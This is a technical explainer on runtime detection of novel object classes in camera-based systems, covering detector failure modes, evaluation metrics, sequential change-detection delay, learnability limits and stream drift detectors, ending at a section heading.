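# Runtime detection of novel object classes in deployed vision systems

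## How a vision system fails on an object class it was not trained on

Runtime detection of novel object classes means detecting, while a camera-based system is operating, a kind of object it has no label for. Most deployed vision systems learn from images that people have sorted into a fixed list of classes, such as car, pedestrian, cyclist and traffic sign. A novel class is a kind of object not on that list. Roads have many such objects, including deer, mattresses and overturned trailers. A runtime monitor checks for them while the model runs and can trigger a warning or a fallback such as slowing down. The information available to the monitor depends on how the underlying model fails, and image classifiers and object detectors fail differently.

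### A wrong label, or no detection at all

A classifier takes one image and returns one label. Its last layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each class on the list, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A classifier's output probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) write the output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of label y given the image x and given that the object belongs to the known set C. If the object is a deer and C has no deer class, that assumption is false and the probability has no useful meaning. They give the example of a diagnostic tool for five skin conditions, which may label a sixth condition as one of the five.

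A classifier that can only choose from a fixed list of classes will mislabel a novel object, but it could in principle spread its probability evenly over the list instead of being confident in one class. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) traces part of the overconfidence to the fact that adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose a three-class model with no deer class gives a clear photograph of a car the logits 9, 7 and 7, and a photograph of a deer the logits 1, −1 and −1. The deer's logits are all 8 lower, which indicates far less evidence for any class, but the car class gets 79% both times because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

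An object detector has a harder job than a classifier because it must also find the objects. It examines many regions of an image and draws labeled boxes around the objects it detects. Most regions contain only background, such as asphalt or sky, so the detector needs a way to reject them. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) sorts detectors by how they do this. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, has an extra "background" class that shares the total probability of 1 with the known classes. RetinaNet scores every class independently, so all scores can be low at once. The YOLO family first computes an "objectness" score, which is supposed to measure whether the region contains any known object.

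All three designs let unknown objects through, although each seems to allow for them. After training on the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset, Faster R-CNN labelled an elephant as a cow with a score of 0.96. Its background class helps less than one would expect because such detectors use each class score separately, without checking whether background scored higher. Background can outscore the correct class even for familiar objects. YOLO's objectness score was also high for many objects outside the training classes. More training data can solve only part of the problem. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) distinguishes "known unknowns", such as grass and sky, which developers can supply as negative examples, from "unknown unknowns", which by definition nobody could supply.

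The detector can also ignore the novel object and return nothing, which *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) treats as equal in risk to a wrong label. This happens partly because training images contain objects that nobody labelled, and the detector learns those as background (*Towards Open World Object Detection*, 2021). A mattress can therefore appear in a thousand training images and still be a novel class, and it is harder to detect because it was unlabelled in them.

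The remaining cause is filtering. A detector typically produces around 1,000 candidate boxes per image and discards those below a confidence threshold, which developers usually tune for accuracy on the known classes. A detector that correctly gives a deer low scores for car, pedestrian and cyclist will therefore drop the box, and with it the low confidence that would be a useful warning in a classifier.

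Detectors often draw no box around an object from a class they were not trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the known classes of a driving dataset and counted an unknown object as found if any box matched it, whatever the label. The detector found 25.5%, 28.7% and 60.9% of the unusual objects in three sets of road images. On the set where it found 60.9%, it also drew 6,772 boxes that matched no unknown object, some of them presumably around ordinary cars. Montoya and colleagues report that a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images in one collection of unknown objects, though that collection did not consist of road scenes.

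Whether a detector has failed when it draws no box around an unknown object depends on its job. Dhamija and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, since a detector should find only what it was built to find. That is right for a program that counts cows in a field, but in a car, the planning software may not brake for an object that has no box. Most monitors can't catch the omission either, because they score only the boxes the detector has already drawn. Segmentation models avoid this problem, as Ilyas and colleagues note, because they label every pixel, so every pixel of the unknown object gets some score.

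### Four situations that look alike from the outside

A system can go wrong on the road without any novel class being present, and the remedy differs from case to case. Let X stand for an image and Y for its correct label. P(X) describes which images occur and how often, P(Y) how common each class is, and P(Y|X) which label belongs to a given image. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software library for checking datasets, uses the fact that the joint distribution splits in two ways:

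P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for the European market as its running example, and the example applies to all four situations.

A Chinese sign with no counterpart on the European list is a novel class, because its probability under P(Y) was zero in training and is now above zero. Hodge and colleagues also place the sign outside the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds) the system is designed for. A novel class can also appear inside that domain, as deer do on European roads.

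A European road sign with only a handful of training images is a rare example of a known class. P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) may all be the same as in training. The sign lies in a low-density region of P(X) that the model never learned properly, but its correct label is one of the classes the model can output. A monitor that marks the sign as unknown is therefore usually counted as wrong, although it may still be sensible for the vehicle to slow down.

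Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look, and therefore in P(X), while the classes and their meaning, and therefore P(Y|X), stay the same. The standard example is a model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

The remaining case is concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes. Suppose a road authority gives an existing sign a new legal meaning. The sign looks the same and appears as often as before, so P(X) is unchanged, but its correct label is different, and therefore P(Y|X) has changed.

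Researchers disagree on where a novel class belongs in this scheme. Hodge and colleagues classify it as label shift, a change in P(Y). So does *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022), which keeps the appearance of the k known classes fixed and adds a class k+1 that occurs only in the new data. Bahavan and colleagues describe it as a change in P(Y|X), with P(X) ideally staying about the same. Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, calls it a special case of drift that affects P(X).

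These are mostly descriptions of one event. If the novel class makes up a share π of the stream, and the known classes otherwise stay as they were, then

P_new(X) = (1 − π) P_old(X) + π P(X | Y = k+1)

Adding a new class changes the label distribution P(Y) by definition. It also changes the image distribution P(X) if the new objects look different from the old mixture, and it changes P(Y|X) in the regions of input space where the new objects fall. The assumption that P(X) stays fixed is reasonable for a benchmark of near-identical bird species, where lighting and background are alike, but it cannot hold strictly. If P(X) were exactly the same, a monitor without labels would receive the same distribution of images as before and could not raise alarms more often.

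For the same reason, such a monitor cannot detect a pure concept shift. In practice the situations mix, and *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) studies a novel class that arrives while the known classes are also shifting. Deer appearing on the road just as autumn fog sets in would be an example. Identifying the novel class then requires stronger assumptions than when only the known classes' proportions change. The boundary of a class can also be unclear. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) mentions a realistic human figure on an advertising board, which resembles a pedestrian but belongs to no trained class.

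Out-of-distribution (OOD) data is any data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, for example because of a novel class or fog. A monitor with a good OOD score may therefore still fail to recognise novel classes.

### An alarm about the stream, a mark on an object

Implicit drift detection uses no labels. It infers that the stream has changed by comparing recent inputs, features or model outputs with a reference set. DataEval's detectors return a p-value and a yes-or-no flag for each incoming batch. A positive flag means that the batch as a whole differs from the reference set, but it may not identify any object in the batch.

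Explicit novelty flagging scores each image, object or pixel and marks it as unknown when the score passes a threshold. Some methods score familiarity instead and mark items that fall below the threshold. A car can brake for a marked object, whereas an alarm about the whole image stream justifies only general caution.

Per-object thresholds and batch drift tests each miss things that the other can catch. Five deer among a thousand objects may change the batch too little for a drift test to detect, a problem the DataEval documentation warns about. A batch test is better suited to thin fog, which may raise every score a little without pushing any one object over the threshold. Some drift tests use only the classifier's confidence, so they cannot distinguish an elephant labelled "cow" at 0.96 from a real cow with the same score.

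A drift alarm and a label marking individual samples as unknown can come from the same measurement. Komorniczak uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and measures the error in each rebuilt sample. The method draws 30 recent errors and 30 reference errors at random, tests whether the recent ones are larger, repeats this fifteen times, and raises a drift alarm when more than 30% of the tests are significant. Separately, it marks a sample as unknown when its error would be improbable among the known classes. The experiments used synthetic tables of numbers, so they show that the combination is feasible but not how well it would work on images.

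The word "explicit" has a second use that causes confusion. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) calls a drift detector explicit when it needs true labels to follow the model's accuracy, and implicit when it works from unlabelled data. Its table lists MINAS and ECSMiner as implicit, although both are explicit in the other sense because they mark individual samples as novel. Error-based drift detection is a clearer name for the kind that needs labels. It is of little use in a moving car, where nobody supplies the true label of each object, and Komorniczak adds that methods which monitor classifier errors do not register a new class until the classifier has adapted to the changed problem.

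### Delay, false alarms and prevalence

Detection delay is the time, or the number of objects or frames, between the first appearance of the novel class and the alarm. It has up to three parts: any wait for evidence, the time the monitor takes to process each input (the computing latency), and, in many systems, a wait for several frames to give the same result before the alarm is raised.

For example, a deer might come into view of a vehicle camera that records 10 frames per second. For the first 0.4 seconds, the deer is too small to get a high novelty score. The monitor must then flag it in three consecutive frames to confirm the detection, which adds 0.2 seconds, and processing the last frame takes another 0.05 seconds. The total delay is 0.65 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 72 km/h travels 13 metres. Computing latency is the easiest part of this delay to measure on a test bench,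 but it accounts for only one metre of that distance.

Most of a drift detector's delay tends to come from waiting for evidence. Komorniczak's streams arrive in batches of 200 samples, and at 20 objects per second a batch takes ten seconds to fill. One of the paper's error measures is the distance from each true change to the nearest alarm. This is close to detection delay but not quite the same, because the nearest alarm can be a false one from before the change.

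Delay figures mean little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Average run length measures this rate as the mean number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed. At 10 frames per second, a run length of 36,000 frames means one false alarm an hour. A stricter threshold increases the run length and usually the delay. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of known objects, independently of one another, its run length is only 20 objects. Requiring a flag in three consecutive frames would cut the chance of a false flag from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000 if errors were independent between frames. But these frames show the same object from nearly the same angle, so their errors are correlated and the real reduction is smaller.

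Prevalence (π in the formula above) is the share of objects in the stream that belong to the novel class. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) also defines it as a proportion of the test observations. Komorniczak's drift experiments set it between 5% and 30%, but it is probably far lower on an ordinary road.

### AUROC and FPR95 on forty objects

Most benchmark results for novelty flagging consist of two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown item gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of one group, known or unknown, that is misclassified when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly.

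Suppose a monitor scores 20 cars, which are known, and 20 deer, which are not:

| Novelty score | Cars | Deer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

There are 400 ways to pair a deer with a car. The 12 high-scoring deer outscore all 20 cars, which makes 240 pairs, and the seven deer at 0.4 outscore 16 cars each, which makes 112. The deer scores higher in 352 of the 400 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.

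FPR95 depends on which group the 95% refers to, so it is hard to interpret unless the convention is stated. To catch 19 of the 20 deer, the threshold must be just below 0.4, which wrongly flags four cars (20%). To accept 19 of the 20 cars, the threshold must be between 0.5 and 0.7, which lets eight deer pass as known (40%). Both conventions are in use. Hodge and colleagues suggest writing a safety requirement as a false positive rate at a given true positive rate for OOD detection, which makes the unknown objects the group to catch. Montoya and colleagues set their threshold so that 95% of the known samples pass.

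Neither number depends on how common novel objects are, so both make a monitor look better than it would be on the road, where such objects are rare. At the threshold that catches 95% of the deer, 19 of the 23 flags in the example are correct. If only one object in a thousand were a deer, the monitor would catch nine or ten deer among 10,000 objects and also flag about 2,000 cars, so roughly one flag in 210 would be correct.

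Missed objects distort the metrics further, because an object without a box has no score. If the detector had drawn no boxes around the eight low-scoring deer, they would drop out of the calculation. AUROC would rise to 1.0 and FPR95 would fall to zero under either convention, even though the detector had missed 40% of the deer. Montoya and colleagues found this flaw in the standard benchmark for object detectors, where the published scores for one set of unknown objects were based on only about 40% of its images. They add unknown recall, the share of all labelled unknown objects that the system finds and marks as unknown, which would be 60% in the example. Measuring it requires every unknown object in the test images to be labelled, which the existing datasets do not guarantee.

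## What mathematics says about how fast a new class can be detected

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates known from unknown objects, but not how quickly a new class is detected. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics long used in industrial quality control, studies how soon a monitor can detect a change in a data stream when its average run length, the mean time to a false alarm, must stay above a set value. The theory gives a minimum detection delay that no monitor meeting this requirement can beat. This minimum delay is long for a new class that is rare and resembles the known ones.

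### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a monitor gives every object a novelty score. The scores follow a density f₀ before the new class arrives and f₁ afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x,

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

is positive when x is more likely after the change than before it. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up these values and never lets the total fall below zero:

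W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), with W_0 = 0

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which the new evidence would first have to cancel.

Take a stream in which known objects score around 0 and, after the change, 5% of objects are novel and score around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Five objects in a row might give:

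| Score x | ℓ(x) | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| −1.0 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3.0 | +1.30 | 1.34 |
| 2.0 | +0.28 | 1.61 |

A single score can lower W by at most 0.05, because a familiar-looking object is only slightly less likely after the change. Before the change, ℓ averages −0.012 and W stays near zero. After the change, ℓ averages +0.019 and W drifts upwards. This positive average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(f₁‖f₀), which measures how much the new stream differs from the old one. It is expressed in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

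In 1971 Gary Lorden gave the problem its first worst-case theory, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, recounts. He measured the delay for a change that comes at the worst moment, after the most misleading history. For a monitor with an average run length of at least γ, the best achievable delay is, for large γ,

delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

CUSUM with the threshold b = ln γ reaches this limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains the formula in terms of supply and demand. Each observation after the change supplies D nats of evidence on average, and the false-alarm budget requires ln γ nats before the monitor may stop. The paper estimates that its own signal supplies about 3.5 nats per token, so a few tokens are enough. The stream in the table supplies only 0.019 nats per object, so it needs many more observations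 for the same false-alarm budget.

With CUSUM, making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the run length as growing like exp(b) and the delay like b/D, so a tenfold longer run length adds ln 10 / D objects to the delay, or about 120 in the example.

### Why a rare class takes so long

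The mixture formula for the new stream, applied to scores, gives f₁ = (1 − π) f₀ + π g, where g is the density of the novel objects' scores and π their prevalence. Write L = g/f₀ for how much more likely a score is for a novel object than for a known one. Then

f₁ / f₀ = 1 + π(L − 1)

If π(L − 1) is small for nearly all objects, expanding the logarithm gives

D(f₁‖f₀) ≈ (π²/2) · E₀[(L − 1)²]

where E₀ is the average over known objects. The term in π alone drops out because L averages exactly 1 over known objects. The delay therefore grows as 1/π², and halving the prevalence makes it four times as long.

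Prevalence enters twice because only a share π of the objects carries any evidence, and the monitor must also discount the evidence from each one. In the example, a score of 2 is 7.4 times as likely for a novel object as for a known one. But 95% of the objects in the stream are still known ones, so a score of 2 is only 1.3 times as likely after the change as before it.

The square law holds only if the scores of known and novel objects overlap. If known objects almost never score as high as novel ones, each novel object is nearly conclusive by itself, D grows roughly in proportion to π, and the delay grows as 1/π. The example lies between these extremes. At a prevalence of 5%, the quadratic approximation gives a D more than three times the true value. Lowering the prevalence from 5% to 1% multiplies the first-order delay by about 14, compared with 5 under the 1/π law and 25 under the square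 law.

### Waiting for one flag, or for several

Explicit novelty flagging can also serve as a change detector if the monitor raises an alarm at the first object above a threshold. Statisticians call this a Shewhart chart. Its mean run length is 1 divided by the false positive rate. After the change, each object has a chance π of being novel and, if novel, a chance of passing the threshold equal to the true positive rate (TPR), so the mean wait is

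1 / (π × TPR)

objects, ignoring the few false flags. The wait grows as 1/π whatever the overlap. The weakness of the rule is that it forgets. Ten scores just below the threshold count for nothing.

Many systems see each object in several frames and require k flags in n frames. If errors were independent between frames, the chance of passing would be

P = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^{n−j}

where p is the chance of a flag in one frame and C(n, j) counts the ways to choose j frames out of n. Set the threshold so that a known object passes it in 1% of frames, and require three flags in five. The chance of a false alarm falls to about 1 in 100,000 per object. A novel object from the example passes in 37% of frames and gets three flags in five with a probability of 27%. A single-frame rule with the same false-alarm rate would catch 1.2% of them. The improvement comes from having five independent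 looks at each object, which a camera does not really provide.

### Pooling against flagging in one example

Comparing CUSUM with the flag rule shows the value of pooling evidence across objects, which only CUSUM does. Suppose each object gets one score, drawn from N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, if the object is known and from N(m,1) if it is novel. The prevalence is 5%. The monitor may raise one false alarm per 100,000 objects, which puts the flag threshold at 4.26 and the CUSUM threshold at ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5.

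| | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the score | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Novel objects above the flag threshold | 1.2% | 40% |
| D, in nats per object | 0.019 | 0.22 |
| Mean wait for a flag, in objects | about 1,700 | about 50 |
| CUSUM delay, in objects | about 590 | about 50 |

Pooling detects a new class about three times as fast as the flag when the score is mediocre, but it gains almost nothing when the score is very good, because either method then needs only two or three novel objects. Pooling's advantage grows as the limit on false alarms gets stricter. At one false alarm per million objects and m = 2, the flag takes about 6,800 objects to detect the class and CUSUM takes about 710.

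The CUSUM figures are first-order approximations and probably overestimate the delay. A threshold of ln γ guarantees a run length of at least γ but often gives a much longer one, so a lower threshold could be used to raise the alarm earlier. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that a slight variant of CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. A well-tuned CUSUM therefore cannot be slower than the flag rule by that measure. At a prevalence of 1% and m = 2, the formula gives a delay of about 8,500 objects for both, which suggests that it is inaccurate for CUSUM at low prevalence.

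A much larger reservation is that CUSUM here requires exact knowledge of f₀, g and π, which no one has in deployment. A designer who knew only that the average score would rise by 0.1, as it does with 5% of objects at m = 2, could run CUSUM for a shift of the whole distribution from N(0,1) to N(0.1,1). D would then fall to 0.005 and the delay would rise to about 2,300 objects, longer than the wait for a single flag. Much of the advantage of pooling in the table therefore comes from knowing that a few objects will score very high.

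Uncertainty about the old stream also delays detection. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of one known distribution before the change and one after it "extremely oversimplified". It proves a limit on detection speed when the old distribution is known only to belong to some class. The limit depends on the divergence between the new stream and the closest member of that class. For a camera, the class would include every normal combination of light, weather and traffic. If a wet evening with no new objects can produce almost the same scores as a dry one with 5% deer, the divergence is close to zero and the delay has no useful upper limit.

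Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection*, describe a detector that needs fewer assumptions. It estimates the mean of each of two adjoining stretches of data and raises an alarm when the confidence intervals no longer overlap. Its guarantees on false alarms and delay need only a bound on the variance and a bounded region that contains every possible mean. This generality makes detection slower, and they report that specialised detectors do better on data with a simple structure, such as one-dimensional data without heavy tails.

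### The first deer

At a prevalence of 5%, 590 objects include about 30 novel ones, so CUSUM with m = 2 would raise its alarm at around the thirtieth deer, and the flag rule at around the eighty-fifth. A vehicle must respond to the first deer, and pooling can't help it do so, because one deer with a typical score of 2 adds 0.28 to a total that must reach 11.5. A deer would need a score above 8 to trigger the alarm alone.

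The theory also assumes that the change lasts, with novel objects continuing to arrive at the same rate. This assumption fits a new type of delivery robot spreading through a city. An operator who pools scores from a fleet could collect 30 sightings quickly and decide to retrain the model. If a deer crosses the road only once, a change detector may correctly register almost no change in the stream.

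A threshold is the right kind of rule for detecting the first object of a new class. Xie and colleagues cite proofs that the Shewhart chart, a threshold rule, maximises the probability of detecting a change at the moment it occurs, for a given false-alarm rate. Performance then depends on the quality of the score. With one false flag per 100,000 known objects, a score with m = 2 catches the first deer only 1.2% of the time, although its AUROC of 0.92 would look respectable in a benchmark. Catching it 95% of the time would require m = 5.9, an AUROC of about 0.99999. If one false flag per 20 known objects were acceptable, the score with m = 2 would catch the first deer 64% of the time, but the vehicle's response to a flag would have to be mild enough to make that often.

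### When no algorithm can learn a good score

The calculations so far take the score as given. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory to study whether training on known classes can produce a good score. They call OOD detection learnable if one algorithm, trained only on known classes, approaches the lowest error its model family allows as the training set grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of known and novel distributions under consideration.

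Fang and colleagues' central negative result concerns overlap, meaning images that both a known and a novel class can produce. For example, a few dark pixels at 150 metres may be a dog, which is a known class, or a deer, which is a novel one. The best decision depends on how common deer are, and the training data don't contain that information. If error is plotted against the prevalence of the novel class, any fixed classifier gives a straight line. With overlap, the lowest achievable error is a bent line, because the best classifier changes as deer become more common, so no single classifier achieves the lowest error at every prevalence. The proof requires a model family that could reach zero error on the known and on the novel objects taken separately. They conjecture that detection may sometimes remain learnable when the known classes also overlap with each other.

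Even with the overlap removed, detection remains unlearnable over the full set of combinations if the model family can accept infinitely many different inputs as known and has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. Ordinary neural networks of fixed size meet both conditions when the inputs are continuous. For fully connected networks, and for common scores based on softmax, detection becomes learnable in this setting exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images formally meet the finiteness condition. But there are about 10^7,400 possible colour images of just 32 × 32 pixels, and a learner could satisfy the theorem by memorising the known images and flagging all others.

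The difficulty remains even when no threshold has to be chosen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the earlier paper, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which uses no threshold and ignores prevalence. For AUROC, the conflict is between different novel classes. If deer overlap with dogs and overturned trailers overlap with parked lorries, the best ranking for detecting deer rates dog-like images as most likely to be novel, while the best ranking for detecting trailers rates lorry-like images as most likely to be novel. Training on known classes gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

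In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the result for classes that do not overlap. They dropped the limits on the model family and let the required number of training images vary from case to case, and still found that no algorithm succeeds in every case. No algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π), where π is the prevalence of the new class. At a prevalence of 5%, that bound is 4.75%, only slightly below the 5% error of a monitor that never flags anything.

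Both groups also asked what restores learnability. The simplest sufficient condition is a gap. If every novel object lies at least a known distance τ from every known one, in pixels or in the features a network computes, the monitor can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It then never misses a novel object, and its false flags become rarer as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri's results for other conditions are less intuitive:

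| Assumption about known and novel inputs | Does some algorithm succeed with enough data? | Can one fix the amount of data in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least τ | Yes | Only if the known inputs also fit in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the known inputs also fit in a region of limited size |
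| No overlap, and the known inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

A "yes" in the last column can still mean an impractical amount of data. Covering a ball of radius 10τ in 20 dimensions takes at least 10²⁰ balls of radius τ, although real image features probably fill a much smaller region. Fang and colleagues treat "far-OOD" benchmarks, such as handwritten digits shown to a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, as cases with a gap between known and new classes. In "near-OOD" tasks, the new classes resemble the known ones. Some of these tasks may involve overlap between the two, and Fang and colleagues leave open when such tasks are feasible.

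These worst-case theorems rule out a detector that works for every conceivable novel class, but a particular detector may still do well on deer. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. On a road, a novel object may also become easier to distinguish from known classes as the vehicle approaches. A deer that passes for a dog at 150 metres rarely does at 20, but by then there is less time to react.

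Unlabelled data from operation can also help detect novel objects. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) treats the task as ordinary classification between a clean sample of known objects and an unlabelled sample that may contain novel ones. The unlabelled sample provides information about where novel objects lie that the known classes alone can't. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses the same two samples to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of novel objects. This method requires an upper limit on the prevalence of novel objects in the unlabelled sample, and future novel objects must come from the same distribution as those in the sample.

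The sample size Liu and colleagues require also grows as 1/π². With the permitted error split evenly between the target and sampling noise, their formula requires about 1.3 million objects in each sample for 95% confidence of catching 90% of novel objects at a prevalence of 5%, and 35 million at 1%. This bound is conservative. In their synthetic experiments, samples of up to 10,000 generally reached the target when novel objects were common, but often fell short when samples were small and novel objects rare. Their method guarantees the detection rate even with a poor score, but a poor score produces more false alarms. The method can't help detect the first deer either, because the unlabelled sample must already contain many.

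### What video does to the formulas

The simple delay formula, the k-in-n calculation and the learnability theorems all assume independent observations, which successive video frames are not.

The three-in-five rule's false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 assumes that the five frames are independent. If they were identical, a known object that passed the threshold once would pass it five times, and the rate would be 1 in 100. The rate for real video lies somewhere between the two and can only be found by measuring it on recordings.

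CUSUM fails in a similar way if it treats every frame as new evidence. Suppose a known but odd-looking car scores 2.5 and stays in view for 20 frames. Each frame adds 0.67, and the total passes the threshold of 11.5 before the car leaves view. About one known object in 160 scores at least 2.5, so a monitor designed for one false alarm in 100,000 objects would produce about one in every 160.

Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent frames, due to T. L. Lai, that replaces each log-likelihood ratio with one conditional on everything seen so far. A frame that repeats the previous one then adds no evidence. Under some regularity conditions, the best delay becomes ln γ / I, where I is the average amount of new evidence per frame. Suppose fog raises every score by the same amount, and the noise has a correlation of ρ between successive frames, which decays geometrically as frames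 get further apart in time. Then I is (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) times its value for independent frames. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 1/19, so a monitor needs 19 times as many frames to collect the same evidence.

This version requires a model of how each score depends on earlier ones, which is harder to obtain than the distribution of single scores. A simpler remedy is to track each object and give it one score, such as its average over the frames so far. This removes most of the repetition within an object, but conditions that different objects share, such as low sun or a dirty lens, can still raise the scores of all the objects on a street at once.

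## Experiments on data streams with a new class added

Researchers measure how quickly a monitor detects a new class, without knowing the score distributions in advance, by building a stream, adding the class at a chosen moment and prevalence, and recording when the alarm comes. They often call the arrival of a new class "concept evolution". *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) classifies a new class that later reappears as recurring.

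According to the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), the most widely studied and applied detectors are those that monitor a model's behaviour or performance. Detectors that track the error rate need the true label of every object, so the experiments below use detectors that work without labels.

### How drift detectors compare old data with new

Unsupervised drift detectors differ in how they compare recent data with a reference set, but a rare class can change the result of any of these comparisons only slightly, even if its members look very unusual.

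Many detectors use a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of values could come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on one number per object, such as a feature or the model's confidence. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max_x | F_ref(x) − F_new(x) |

where F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If a share π of the new objects belongs to a novel class with distribution G, and nothing else has changed, then F_new = (1 − π)F_ref + πG. The gap is π times the gap between F_ref and G, so it can't exceed π.

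At the 5% significance level, a KS test on two windows of n objects each raises an alarm when D, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, exceeds about 1.36·√(2/n). For windows of 200 objects, this threshold is 0.136. A new class that makes up 5% of the objects in one window produces a true gap of at most 0.05, so the test will usually miss it. For the true gap to reach the threshold, each window would need about 1,500 objects if the class makes up 5% of them, and 37,000 if it makes up 1%.

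Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a two-sample test that uses many features at once. It compares the average similarity between two objects from the same window with the average similarity between two objects from different windows. This preserves differences that a single number would hide, but the computing time grows with the square of the window size.

The Discriminative Drift Detector, or D3, trains a simple classifier to separate old data from new. If the classifier succeeds, the data must have changed. D3 measures success by AUROC, calculated between new and old data. Suppose the classifier recognises every member of the novel class perfectly. A random object from the new data then outscores one from the old data whenever it is novel, and otherwise half the time, so the AUROC is

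π + (1 − π)/2 = 0.5 + π/2

At a prevalence of 5%, even a perfect classifier reaches only 0.525.

The One-Class Drift Detector (OCDD) trains a model on the reference data alone and raises an alarm when too large a share of recent objects falls outside the learned region. If the model rejects a share u of known objects and v of novel ones, the expected share rejected rises from u to (1 − π)u + πv when a share π of recent objects is novel. A region drawn tightly around the known data excludes more of the new class but also more known objects, and chance fluctuations in the number of known objects rejected can hide the change.

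Autoencoder-based detectors look for a rise in reconstruction error. Komorniczak's method randomly draws 30 recent errors at a time. When 5% of objects are novel, each draw includes an average of 1.5 errors from novel objects, and about one draw in five includes none. Repeating the draw fifteen times makes the result less dependent on chance but adds no new evidence, because all the draws come from the same 200 recent objects.

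### Waiting for a cluster

ECSMiner and MINAS, two widely used novelty detectors for data streams, hold each object that doesn't fit any known class in a buffer until similar ones arrive. A group of similar outliers is more likely to be a new class than a lone outlier, which may be a car with an odd paint job.

ECSMiner classifies objects with an ensemble of models and clusters the outliers in its buffer. It then checks whether the outliers lie closer to one another than to examples of the known classes. MINAS also clusters its buffer, but compares the centre of each new cluster with the centres of the known ones. It declares a novelty if the distance is above a threshold, and otherwise treats the cluster as an extension of a known class.

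This procedure can separate several new classes that arrive together, which a single drift alarm can't do. Komorniczak points out that it needs extra memory, because the buffer must hold the full feature vector of each outlier. For images, methods usually store embeddings, the shorter lists of numbers that a network computes from each image.

The wait for a cluster is easy to estimate. If a method needs q novel objects in the buffer, the average wait is q times as long as the wait for a single flag, or

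q / (π × TPR)

objects. Suppose q is 50 and the method recognises 90% of novel objects as outliers. At a prevalence of 5%, the buffer fills after about 1,100 objects, compared with 22 for the first outlier. At 1%, it takes about 5,600 objects, or more than four and a half minutes at 20 objects per second.

The real wait may be longer because known objects also enter the buffer. If 3% of known objects look like outliers and the novel class has a prevalence of 1%, known objects outnumber novel ones in the buffer by more than three to one. A method that deletes old entries to save memory may also never hold 50 members of a rare class at once. However, a vehicle can slow down as soon as an object enters the buffer, without waiting for a cluster to confirm a new class.

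### One digit left out of training

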